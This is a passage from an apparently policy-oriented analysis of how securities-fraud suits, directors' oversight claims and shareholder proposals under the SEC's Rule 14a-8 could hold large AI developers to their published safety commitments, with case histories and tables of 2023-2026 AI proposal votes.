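The second defense is the protection for forecasts and plans that come with meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), investors sued because Tesla had said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and then missed the target badly. The Ninth Circuit held that the law protected Tesla's statements because saying it was "on track" was part of announcing the goal.

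A promise to test future models looks a lot like a plan of this kind. In a 2017 case against Quality Systems, the Ninth Circuit held that the protection doesn't cover claims about the present or the past, even when they share a sentence with a forecast. If Google wrote that it had assessed every frontier model so far and would continue to do so, investors could sue over the claim about past assessments if it was untrue, but would struggle to sue over the promise to continue.

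The third defense is that the company said nothing about the risk. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, among other things, and a United Nations agency was about to restrict that fuel's use in shipping. The company didn't discuss the restriction in its filings, and its shares fell about 41 per cent when it announced that it had lost storage contracts. Investors argued that Item 303, the rule on known trends described earlier, had required the company to warn them. In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission can't support a suit under Rule 10b-5(b), even if an SEC rule required the disclosure. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

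If Alphabet's 10-K doesn't mention a failed safety test, investors can't sue under that provision over the omission alone. They would have to argue that the omission made something else in the filing a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and the law is stricter about omissions from an S-1.

A developer that publishes detailed test results therefore runs the risk that some are wrong, while one that publishes nothing runs almost none.

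### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Investors can also sue a company for describing a past event as only a possibility, and they have had more success with this argument than with any complaint about broken promises.

In March 2018 Google's engineers found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data to outside developers for three years. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it couldn't tell who had taken what. According to the complaint, its legal and policy staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would bring immediate interest from regulators, and senior executives decided to keep quiet. In the risk factors of its last 10-K, Alphabet had warned investors about what could happen if its security failed. In its next two quarterly reports, it referred them to those risk factors and stated that there had been "no material changes".

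The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. Alphabet's shares fell by $11.91, $10.75 and $53.01 on three successive days, although the whole market dropped sharply on the third. The district court dismissed the suit, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the quarterly reports. It reasoned that a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports, but the court said that fixing the code did not remove the consequences for a business built on trust.

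The memo mattered at least as much as the wording because it showed that executives had received the information and considered how disclosure would hurt them. An AI developer's internal test report, with a note from the lawyers attached, could help a plaintiff prove the same things. The court rejected the claims based on ten other statements, including all the general promises about privacy.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Alphabet's appeal in March 2022, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Alphabet made about $74 billion in profit in 2023, so the settlement cost it less than two days' profit.

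The Facebook case has lasted longer. In the risk factors of its 10-K for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data. According to the investors, its staff had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users without their permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court let the claim over the risk factors proceed in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), along with claims over Facebook's assurances that users controlled their own data. Two falls in the share price had reduced the company's value by more than $200 billion.

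The Supreme Court heard argument on the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Back in the district court, the company argued that nobody would try to deceive investors through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Judge Edward Davila rejected that argument because the whole purpose of a 10-K is to inform the market. In February 2026 he allowed the central claims to continue and dismissed several others. Nearly eight years after the investors sued, the case had neither gone to trial nor settled.

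Other appeals courts are less friendly to this kind of claim. *SCOTUS Won't Hear Alphabet's Appeal* (Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, 2022) reports that Alphabet told the Supreme Court that the Fourth and Sixth Circuits treat a risk factor as a statement only about the future. In May 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a middle position in a suit against the clothing retailer Gap. Gap had warned that it might misjudge demand when it was already stuck with unsold plus-size clothes. Cornerstone Research explains that the court held investors would not have been misled, because every clothing retailer sometimes misjudges demand. The court distinguished such "ubiquitous risks" from ones tied to a particular event.

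That distinction could matter a great deal for AI. All chatbots make mistakes, so a warning that a model "may" produce inaccurate answers probably misleads nobody. But if a company knew that an attacker had used its model to help shut down a hospital, and warned only that customers "may" misuse its products, the warning would look much more like Alphabet's. Alphabet's AI risk factor is also worded conditionally, which would be a weakness if the company were concealing a serious incident, though nothing in the filing shows that it is.

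Lawyers quickly found an easy precaution. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to add a disclaimer that listing a risk does not imply it hasn't already occurred, and to avoid writing "no material changes" when there has been one. A court might not let such a disclaimer excuse concealing a major incident, but for smaller incidents it lets a company reduce its legal risk without telling investors anything new.

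### Suits over AI so far

Nearly all the SEC's AI cases have been about "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do or how much AI it uses. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that its system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help, but it paid no fine. None of the three cases involved false claims about whether the AI was dangerous.

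The same anti-fraud rule covers false claims about safety, but these are harder to prove false than claims about what a product can do. A customer can see that an ordering system needs a person behind it, but only a few dozen employees may know whether a developer ran a test for dangerous capabilities and what it found. When a company exaggerates its product's abilities, sales also tend to disappoint, so the share price falls without anyone having to expose the lie.

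The SEC also seems unlikely, for now, to bring the first case over an AI safety promise. Alston & Bird (2026) noted in August that private suits were increasing while the SEC's enforcement activity had declined. Investors filed about as many AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Cornerstone Research counted 15 in the half-year and 16 in the full year, while NERA, which classifies cases separately, counted 18 and 17.

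Cornerstone classified seven of the 15 cases as involving companies developing AI, and most of the rest as concerning data centers or hardware. AI cases made up 13 per cent of the main group of filings but accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in market value at the end of the periods covered by the suits. This measure of losses includes price falls unrelated to the alleged fraud, and a few giant companies dominate it. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who works on the data, attributed the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters".

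But Cornerstone also found that investors filed no class actions over cybersecurity in the first half of 2026, for the first time since 2016, even though hackers were still breaking into companies. One likely explanation is that most breaches no longer move share prices enough to make a suit worthwhile. For the same reason, investors may not sue over minor AI incidents.

The suit against Microsoft is one of the cases about exaggerated abilities and business prospects. City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) names Microsoft, its chief executive Satya Nadella and three other executives. The fund sued on 12 June on behalf of people who bought shares between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026. It claims that Microsoft overhyped its Copilot assistant and played down concerns about its AI spending and its dealings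 with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Investor Sues Over AI Spending, Copilot Struggles* (2026). The shares fell by about 10 per cent after disappointing results in January.

The case could still matter for safety if it leads a court to decide how precise a claim about an AI product must be before investors can sue over it. The allegations remain unproven, and any such ruling is some way off. The court appointed Labaton Keller Sucharow as lead lawyers on 8 September, according to the firm's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026).

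None of the cases described here rests on a broken AI safety commitment of the kind that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have made. Cornerstone and NERA don't count safety claims separately, so their totals could include such a suit. The closest cases concern self-driving cars. In August 2025, for example, investors sued Tesla for allegedly hiding the risk that its robotaxis were dangerous, after videos showed them speeding and driving in the wrong lane. That suit concerns the safety of an AI product rather than a promise to test models for catastrophic risks.

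### Suing the directors

A derivative suit avoids several of these problems. The shareholders don't have to find a false statement or show that anyone relied on it.

Most of the law comes from Delaware, where Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were incorporated at the end of 2025. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. Lawyers call a claim of failed oversight a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 decision in which a Delaware judge called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system that would alert them to serious risks, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings. Directors who tried but did a poor job are not liable.

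The standard is hard to meet, but not impossible. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, although the company sold only ice cream. Shareholders made the same argument against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes, and that case settled for $237.5 million.

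*Caremark* claims are hard to apply to AI safety because they usually involve a company breaking the law. When shareholders sued SolarWinds' directors over a major hack, a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any cybersecurity law. Directors are generally free to take business risks, including bad ones. A voluntary safety commitment isn't a law, so a board could abandon it without breaching its *Caremark* duty.

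California's SB 53 may change that for the largest developers, because it requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A board that knew the company was ignoring its framework would be tolerating a violation of state law. This is probably the best route for a future suit, though no court appears to have tested it. The law's penalties are small for companies of this size, so a suit would be worth bringing only if the same failure had cost the company much more than the penalty.

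Shareholders need evidence before they sue. Delaware law lets them inspect company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and many successful *Caremark* claims began with such a request. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right. Shareholders can now generally get only formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received, and they must describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity". To get emails or other informal records, they usually must show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

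Under the amendments, it matters whether safety results reach the board. If researchers brief only the chief executive, the formal records may contain nothing about a failed test. Shareholders could argue that this gap proves the board had no system for overseeing the risk, as in the Blue Bell case, but they would first have to know enough to suspect a problem. Microsoft's board oversees the company's framework, so there ought to be some records to inspect, but a shareholder of Amazon might find very little.

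Before suing, shareholders must also either ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors couldn't consider such a request impartially. This is another reason most of these suits fail early.

### The Meta directors' settlement

The best example of a derivative suit over broken promises is the one against Meta's directors. Facebook had told users they could keep their information private, then repeatedly made it public or shared it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order banning it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC accused Facebook of violating the order, and the company paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

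Shareholders obtained internal records through a Delaware court and sued. They claimed that Zuckerberg and other directors had knowingly let the company violate the order, and that the board had then agreed to pay the FTC too much to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in penalties and costs. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

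The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The defendants' side agreed to pay Meta $190 million, a little over 2 per cent of what the shareholders had wanted but still large for a derivative suit. Alphabet's directors had also settled a derivative suit that year, over antitrust compliance. A settlement produces no ruling on whether the directors acted in bad faith, so later plaintiffs can't rely on it as precedent.

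This case was viable only because the FTC's order had turned the original privacy promises to users into a legal obligation that directors could be accused of ignoring. AI safety commitments have no equivalent at federal level.

Several other plaintiffs went after the same company over its treatment of users' data:

| Plaintiff | Basis of the claim | Result | Available against a private company? |
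|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Violating the 2012 order | $5 billion penalty, 2019 | Yes |
| SEC | Describing data misuse as hypothetical | $100 million settlement, 2019 | Rarely; it concerned public filings |
| Facebook users | Sharing their data without permission | $725 million settlement, upheld in 2025 | Yes |
| Shareholders, for the company | Failed oversight by directors | $190 million settlement, 2025 | Yes |
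| Investors | Securities fraud | Still open in February 2026 | Yes, but harder to bring as a class |
| New Mexico | False statements to the public | $25 billion, ordered in 2026 | Yes |

The claims overlap but are not identical, and New Mexico's also covered statements about hate speech and misinformation. Even so, the two largest sums by far came from cases that governments brought under laws that apply whether or not a company is listed.

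### When the share price does not move

A safety failure may leave the share price untouched because investors don't hear about it, don't care, or expect someone else to bear the cost. Investors who want to sue for fraud then have to wait until the price falls. In the Facebook case, the shares fell nearly 7 per cent on the first trading day after the privacy revelations of March 2018, but rose more than 9 per cent in April after good results. The biggest fall, of nearly 19 per cent, came in July, when the company reported slower growth. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the investors had plausibly linked that fall to the revelations. Investors suing over AI safety could likewise point to a later loss of customers if they could connect it to the original lie. They would have to file within two years of discovering the fraud and within five years of the violation.

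A quick recovery in the share price also reduces what they can collect. The 1995 act caps damages at the difference between the purchase price and the average share price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the shares return to their old level within a week or two, they may have almost nothing to claim.

Even a large fall in the share price may not be enough. Investors sued Boeing over its assurances about safety after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. On 20 July 2026 the Fourth Circuit reversed the order that let them sue as a class, because they had not explained how to calculate the "artificial inflation" in the share price on any given day, according to Cornerstone Research. The calculation could be harder still for an AI developer. Investors suing Alphabet, for example, would have to estimate how much of its value depends on the belief that Google tests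 its models properly, and there is no obvious way to do that.

Even if the share price has not fallen, shareholders can bring a derivative suit if they can show that the directors acted in bad faith and that the company was harmed in some other way, such as by a fine or the cost of settling with victims. The SEC can seek a penalty without proving that investors relied on a false statement or lost money, but it must prove that the statement was material.

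A state may not need to show any effect on investors. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of outside app developers after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta argued that the state had not proven any harm and that it should pay at most $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than 70 times what Alphabet paid its investors over Google+.

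## Getting an AI proposal onto the ballot

A shareholder proposal lets investors raise AI safety before something goes wrong, whereas they can sue only after it has cost them money. Someone who has owned $2,000 of Alphabet stock for three years can usually put a request to every other shareholder at the company's expense. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which gives shareholders this right, so anyone planning a proposal for 2027 needs to know how the rule works and what they could do without it.

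### The procedure

The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* contains the full text of the rule, written as questions and answers. A shareholder has to take these steps in order:

1. Own enough shares for long enough. The minimum is $2,000 worth for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Shareholders can't pool their shares to reach it, and they must undertake to keep them until the meeting.
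2. Write the proposal in no more than 500 words, including any argument in its favor. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting.
3. Get it to the company's head office at least 120 days before the anniversary of last year's proxy statement, with proof of ownership and some times for a discussion with the company. Alphabet dated its last proxy statement 24 April 2026, so proposals for its 2027 meeting are due around 25 December 2026.
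4. Correct any mistakes. The company has 14 days to point out a procedural defect, and the shareholder then has 14 days to fix it. Nobody can fix a missed deadline.
5. Answer any attempt at exclusion. A company that wants to leave the proposal out must send its reasons to the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. The burden of justifying the exclusion is on the company.
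6. Present the proposal at the meeting, or send a representative. If neither turns up and there is no good excuse, the company may exclude all of that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

Before the SEC amended the rule in 2020, holding $2,000 in shares for one year was enough to submit a proposal, according to an SEC guide. The longer holding periods now required matter most at newly listed companies. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading can't submit a proposal until November 2027, and then only with $25,000 worth.

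Shareholders can resubmit a defeated proposal, but the company can exclude it if the latest vote on substantially the same subject took place within the previous three calendar years and support was below a threshold. The threshold is 5 per cent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the previous five years, 15 per cent if twice, and 25 per cent if three times or more.

Many AI proposals win enough votes to meet the first threshold but not the second. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked Alphabet to assess the risks of using data improperly to train its AI. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that the proposal won 12.4 per cent in 2025 and 12.3 per cent in 2026. That was enough to resubmit the proposal after one vote but not after two, so Alphabet could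 now keep the subject off its ballot until 2030. The founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta make the higher thresholds especially hard to reach.

At Microsoft, a proposal asking the company to report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights won more than 26 per cent of the vote in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That would clear even the highest threshold for resubmission, and the proposal is on the ballot again for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026.

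### How a company can keep a proposal off the ballot

The rule lists 13 grounds for exclusion. A careful writer can avoid most of them. For instance, a proposal that orders the board to act may be improper under state law, so nearly all AI proposals are worded as requests. Three objections are harder to avoid: that the proposal deals with ordinary business, that it would micromanage the company, and that the company has already done what is being requested.

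The SEC added the ordinary business ground in 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). In its best-known early test, during the Vietnam War, shareholders asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm. Dow objected on ordinary business and other grounds, and the SEC let it exclude the proposal without explaining why. In 1970 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider. Dow then put the proposal to a vote anyway, where it won less than 3 per cent, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

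The SEC eventually settled on a compromise, which it restated in its 1998 release, *Amendments to Rules on Shareholder Proposals*. Companies may exclude proposals about running the business from day to day, unless the proposals raise a social policy issue significant enough to go beyond those tasks. Even a proposal on an important issue must not micromanage the company by going into complex matters that shareholders as a group can't judge well. Micromanagement is therefore part of the ordinary business ground for exclusion, although people often discuss it separately.

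For an AI developer, almost everything about safety could count as ordinary business, because its managers routinely decide which models to build, how to test them and when to release them. A proposal has to persuade the reader that the danger is a matter of public policy, and leave the details to the managers.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, got AI proposals onto the ballot for Apple's and Disney's 2024 shareholder meetings. It asked each company to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Both companies tried to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, but in January 2024 SEC staff found that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the companies. The wording helped because it did not ask the companies to stop using AI, adopt particular guidelines or meet any technical standard, and a company with no guidelines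 could have said so in its report.

Apple had won an earlier dispute over a much more specific proposal. In December 2016, SEC staff let Apple exclude a request for a plan to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, on the ground that it micromanaged the company. Climate change was at least as significant a policy issue then as AI was in 2024, so staff probably treated the two proposals differently because the climate proposal set a target and a date.

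Shareholders can still use a proposal to ask for more than a report. Some Amazon shareholders proposed that the company stop selling facial recognition software to governments unless its board concluded that the technology did not contribute to human rights violations. In 2019 SEC staff refused to let Amazon exclude the proposal, which would have seriously restricted a product but left the judgment about human rights to the board.

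A company can keep a proposal off the ballot if it has already "substantially implemented" it, even if it hasn't done exactly what the proposal asks. SEC staff traditionally considered whether the company's existing policies compared favorably with the request and met its essential objective. This is awkward for anyone concerned with safety commitments, because a company could publish a loose safety framework and then cite it to exclude a proposal for a stricter one. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have all published safety frameworks. The SEC proposed in 2022 to make this exclusion harder to use but withdrew the plan in June 2025, according to the law firm Weil.

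The best response is to ask about compliance, because a company can publish a framework without reporting whether it followed it. The table applies the same approach to some invented requests.

| Request | Likely objection | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| The board must halt training of dangerous models | Improper under state law, because it is binding | Request that the board report on when it would halt training |
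| Report on how often the chatbot gives wrong answers | Ordinary business | Report on the risk that the chatbot helps users build weapons |
| Give outside testers 90 days with every model before release | Micromanagement | Report on how the company decides that outside testing is adequate |
| Publish a safety framework | Substantial implementation | Report on whether the company followed its framework last year |

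The versions more likely to reach the ballot are also weaker. Three of the four replace an action with a report about it, and a company could comply with all four without making any model safer. But a report on whether the company followed its framework could be precise enough for investors to sue over if it were false.

### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, SEC staff informally settled most disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company asked for a "no-action" letter, in which staff agreed not to recommend enforcement if it left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, but companies usually included a proposal if staff refused to issue a letter.

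In February 2025 the staff made it easier for companies to exclude proposals. They replaced guidance from 2021, under which they considered whether an issue mattered to society, and now also consider whether it matters to the particular company. They also restored an older, stricter approach to micromanagement. Minerva Analytics, a shareholder voting adviser, reported a surge in exclusion requests afterwards.

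The Apple and Disney decisions are therefore weaker precedents, since staff made them under the 2021 guidance. An AI developer would still struggle to argue that AI risk was insignificant to its business, but a film studio might succeed. The change on micromanagement threatens proposals at the developers more, because a shareholder who wants to hold Google to a particular safety test has to describe the test.

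SEC chairman Paul Atkins went further that October, questioning in a speech whether Delaware law allows shareholders to put advisory proposals to a vote at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, he had "high confidence" that staff would let a company exclude an advisory proposal on that ground if it supplied a lawyer's opinion. Under a note in Rule 14a-8, however, the SEC will assume such a proposal is proper unless the company proves otherwise.

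The same month, Microsoft left a proposal for an independent chair out of its proxy statement without waiting any longer for SEC staff, who had not replied before a government shutdown began. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) described this as unusual, but the practice soon became normal. On 17 November the staff announced that, because of the shutdown and a backlog of other filings, they would review exclusion requests for the 2026 season only when a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law.

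Companies could still get a letter from SEC staff saying they did not object to an exclusion. Keel, May and colleagues explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that a company only had to state, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and staff did not check whether this was right. On 14 August 2026, staff stopped sending even these letters and dropped the exception for state law. Companies must still file their reasons 80 days ahead, but the SEC will not respond.

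Keel and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Day, think the August change made little practical difference because the letters had contained no legal judgment, which seems right. The important change came in November 2025, when shareholders lost a free way to have a neutral official overrule the company. After that, they could only sue, and six did so during the 2026 season.

### What happened at Amazon

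Amazon offers the clearest comparison between the two systems because it tries to exclude far more proposals than Alphabet or Meta. For its 2025 meeting, it sought to exclude 12, according to Glass Lewis. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. For 2026, when SEC staff did not review the exclusions, Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

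In 2025, four of the nine contested proposals reached the ballot after staff review. At that rate, about three of the seven in 2026 would have reached it, but none did. The numbers are small, Amazon may have picked stronger cases in 2026, and some of the seven shareholders may have withdrawn their proposals. Still, one would expect a fall like this if a company no longer had to persuade anyone.

Glass Lewis counted exclusions on all subjects together, so its figures don't show how many of Amazon's 19 attempts concerned AI. Readers can find out by checking the notices, because Amazon had to file each proposal and its reasons for excluding it with the SEC. Without that check, the figures are evidence of how easily Amazon can exclude a proposal, but not that it singled out proposals about AI.

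Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in 2025 and one in 2026, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026. Across the three companies, 2026 was the first year in which ten or more AI proposals reached a vote, so the end of staff review did not keep AI proposals off the ballot.

*Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, by Ising, Mueller and colleagues, reports that companies across the market excluded fewer proposals than before. Some companies may have included a proposal because they preferred a vote to a lawsuit. In mid-2026 Atkins cited the season as proof that the staff's involvement was unnecessary. He described ending that involvement as taking "the training wheels" off the process, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, by Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell.

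Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues, writing on behalf of investors who file proposals, argue in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that proposals on new subjects such as AI did worse than others because there were few earlier staff decisions to go by. In their figures, 28 per cent of exclusions relied on ordinary business grounds, and in about 64 per cent of those the earlier decisions did not settle the question. These doubtful cases therefore made up roughly 18 per cent of all exclusions. They also include old proposals with new wording, so only some concern AI.

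They also claim that companies were more willing to exclude proposals from small shareholders, who could not afford to sue. This is plausible, and Atkins's count of only six lawsuits can't refute it, because the count omits shareholders who couldn't afford to sue. The petition also reasonably argues that companies had a reason to behave well while they thought the suspension was temporary, and may become more aggressive now that it looks permanent.

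### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC published *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, which would remove the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents.

The SEC's main argument is that it never had the power to make Rule 14a-8. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies solicit proxies, the forms shareholders use to authorize someone else to vote on their behalf. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress did not also authorize the SEC to decide which matters shareholders may vote on, because corporate governance is a matter for the company's home state. He adds that changing the rule's details would not solve the problem, because any federal definition of "ordinary business" would still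 override state law.

Opponents reply that Section 14(a) is broad, allowing the SEC to make proxy rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Lewis and colleagues, who wrote before the September proposal, list four occasions between 1976 and 2022 on which the SEC affirmed its authority over shareholder proposals. A federal appeals court had upheld that authority in *SEC v. Transamerica* (1947).

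Much depends on whether one sees the rule as a matter of disclosure or of governance. The SEC adopted it in 1942 to improve disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most shareholders voted by proxy before the meeting and never attended. If management knew that someone would raise a proposal but left it out of the proxy statement, these shareholders would vote without knowing about it, which the SEC considered misleading. The original rule did little more than require companies to include any proposal that was a proper subject for shareholders.

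Since then the SEC has added holding periods, thresholds and most of the 13 grounds for exclusion, and these look much more like governance. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down another SEC rule, meant to stop listed companies from taking votes away from existing shareholders, because it went beyond disclosure. Atkins's argument is therefore stronger against the exclusions than against the basic duty to print proposals. But the SEC could fix that problem by repealing the exclusions and keeping the duty. Companies would then have to print many more proposals, which nobody in business seems to be asking for.

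The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), also argues on policy grounds that the original justifications for the rule are less compelling today and that a federal rule has held back the development of state law. Atkins had earlier complained that one person was behind about 41 per cent of the proposals voted on in the latest season, and that only 8 per cent of that person's proposals won a majority.

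According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), the SEC expects abolishing the rule to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Alphabet took in $49,000 of revenue about every five seconds in 2024, so for the largest AI developers the cost is a poor reason to abolish the rule. McRitchie, a shareholder activist who opposes the plan, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3 per cent rise in the share price relative to the market. That is a large benefit if it is real, but the research covers governance proposals that passed, so it is weak evidence about advisory AI proposals that lose.

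The comment period closed on 20 November 2026. In early December the rule was still in force, and McRitchie expected that the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season. He wants Congress to press for the present rule to apply to proposals already submitted, but shareholders have no guarantee that it will. Someone who wants an AI proposal on Alphabet's 2027 ballot should still meet the December deadline, because missing it would give the company a sure ground for excluding the proposal.

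### What would remain without it

State law would decide whether shareholders could make advisory proposals, and Delaware's law is unclear. Its corporate statute lets shareholders deal with "proper business" at an annual meeting but does not define the term. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a binding bylaw change could be a proper subject for shareholders, but it rejected the bylaw in question because it might have forced directors to breach their duties. According to Ising and colleagues, no comparable ruling covers advisory proposals. Nearly all AI proposals are advisory, so Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could argue that their shareholders had no right to raise them.

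Other states might adopt rules like those in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has let eligible companies require anyone making a proposal to have held $1 million in voting shares, or 3 per cent of the voting stock, for at least six months. The shareholder must also seek support from holders of 67 per cent of the voting power. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the lowest federal minimum. A pension fund could easily meet it, but might not want to pay for a campaign aimed at two-thirds of the votes.

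Companies' bylaws could also give shareholders the right to make proposals. Ising and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Gibson Dunn, suggest that such bylaws use objective tests, such as a large shareholding, which would avoid arguments about what counts as ordinary business. This would be simpler and might make it easier for a large investor to get an AI proposal onto the ballot than it is now, but small shareholders would lose out. Boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, so the right might disappear just when shareholders wanted to use it. In 1947, the *Transamerica* court stopped a company from using a bylaw to block proposals, but it relied on the federal rule that the SEC now wants to repeal.

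Shareholders could still make a proposal from the floor of the meeting if state law allowed it and they had given the notice the bylaws required. By then most investors would already have sent in their proxies. If the proposal was not on the company's proxy card, the managers holding those proxies could generally vote them against it, as long as the proxy statement had described the proposal and how they meant to vote.

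To prevent this, a shareholder can run a separate proxy campaign. Under the current Rule 14a-4(c), the managers lose their discretion if the shareholder files a proxy statement and sends it to holders of enough votes to pass the proposal. The company can then vote its proxies on the proposal only if it puts the proposal on its own card. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers used this method to get five advisory proposals onto the card of Warrior Met Coal, an Alabama mining company. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes, a campaigner could apparently satisfy the mailing requirement by sending the proxy statement to him alone, but he could also defeat the proposal on his own.

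The SEC's September plan would weaken this method too. It would let managers vote the proxies they hold on any proposal left off the card, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to stop them. Large funds might tick the box routinely, but many small investors would not notice it. The published result would combine investors' opinions with votes managers cast using other people's shares, so a low level of support for an AI proposal would be weak evidence of what shareholders thought of it.

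Investors could also vote against directors, since abolishing Rule 14a-8 would not affect elections. Lewis and colleagues expect them to do so more often. But the company may not be able to tell whether a vote against a director is a complaint about a safety test or about pay.

Finally, a company can promise to keep accepting proposals. Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center won the promise in a settlement after submitting a proposal on the subject. The group has made similar requests to Procter & Gamble and Oracle.

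These reports establish that Microsoft made a promise, but a shareholder who plans to rely on it should get the exact terms. Microsoft may have kept the right to use all 13 grounds for exclusion. If so, it could still reject an AI proposal as ordinary business, with no SEC staff to disagree. A settlement might also give only the National Legal and Policy Center a contractual claim to enforce the promise. Microsoft holds its annual meetings in December, so "through 2027" probably covers just one meeting after this year's.

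## What the AI proposals asked for and how shareholders voted

Between December 2023 and June 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon voted more than two dozen times on proposals about AI or the cloud services that run it, and rejected every one. None of the proposals in the table below asked a company to keep, strengthen or report on its safety framework, and none was about catastrophic risk.

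The last column shows certified support, the percentage in favor with every vote counted, including the founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta. Names in brackets are proponents. The boards opposed all of these proposals.

| Subject | Company | Request | Certified support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Microsoft (Arjuna Capital, Open MIC) | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and how well the company's remedies work | 21.2% (Dec 2023), 18.7% (Dec 2024) |
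| Misinformation | Alphabet (Vancity Investment Management) | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% (June 2026) |
| Training data | Microsoft | Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | 36.2% (Dec 2024), 13.4% (Dec 2025) |
| Training data | Alphabet (National Legal and Policy Center) | The same | 12.4% (June 2025), 12.3% (June 2026) |
| Training data | Meta (National Legal and Policy Center) | The same | 9.9% (May 2025), 10.2% (May 2026) |
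| Training data | Amazon | The same | 10.8% (May 2025) |
| Oversight | Alphabet (United Church of Canada pension plan) | Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% (June 2026) |
| Oversight | Amazon (a warehouse worker) | Set up a worker-oriented AI advisory council | 0.0006% (May 2026) |
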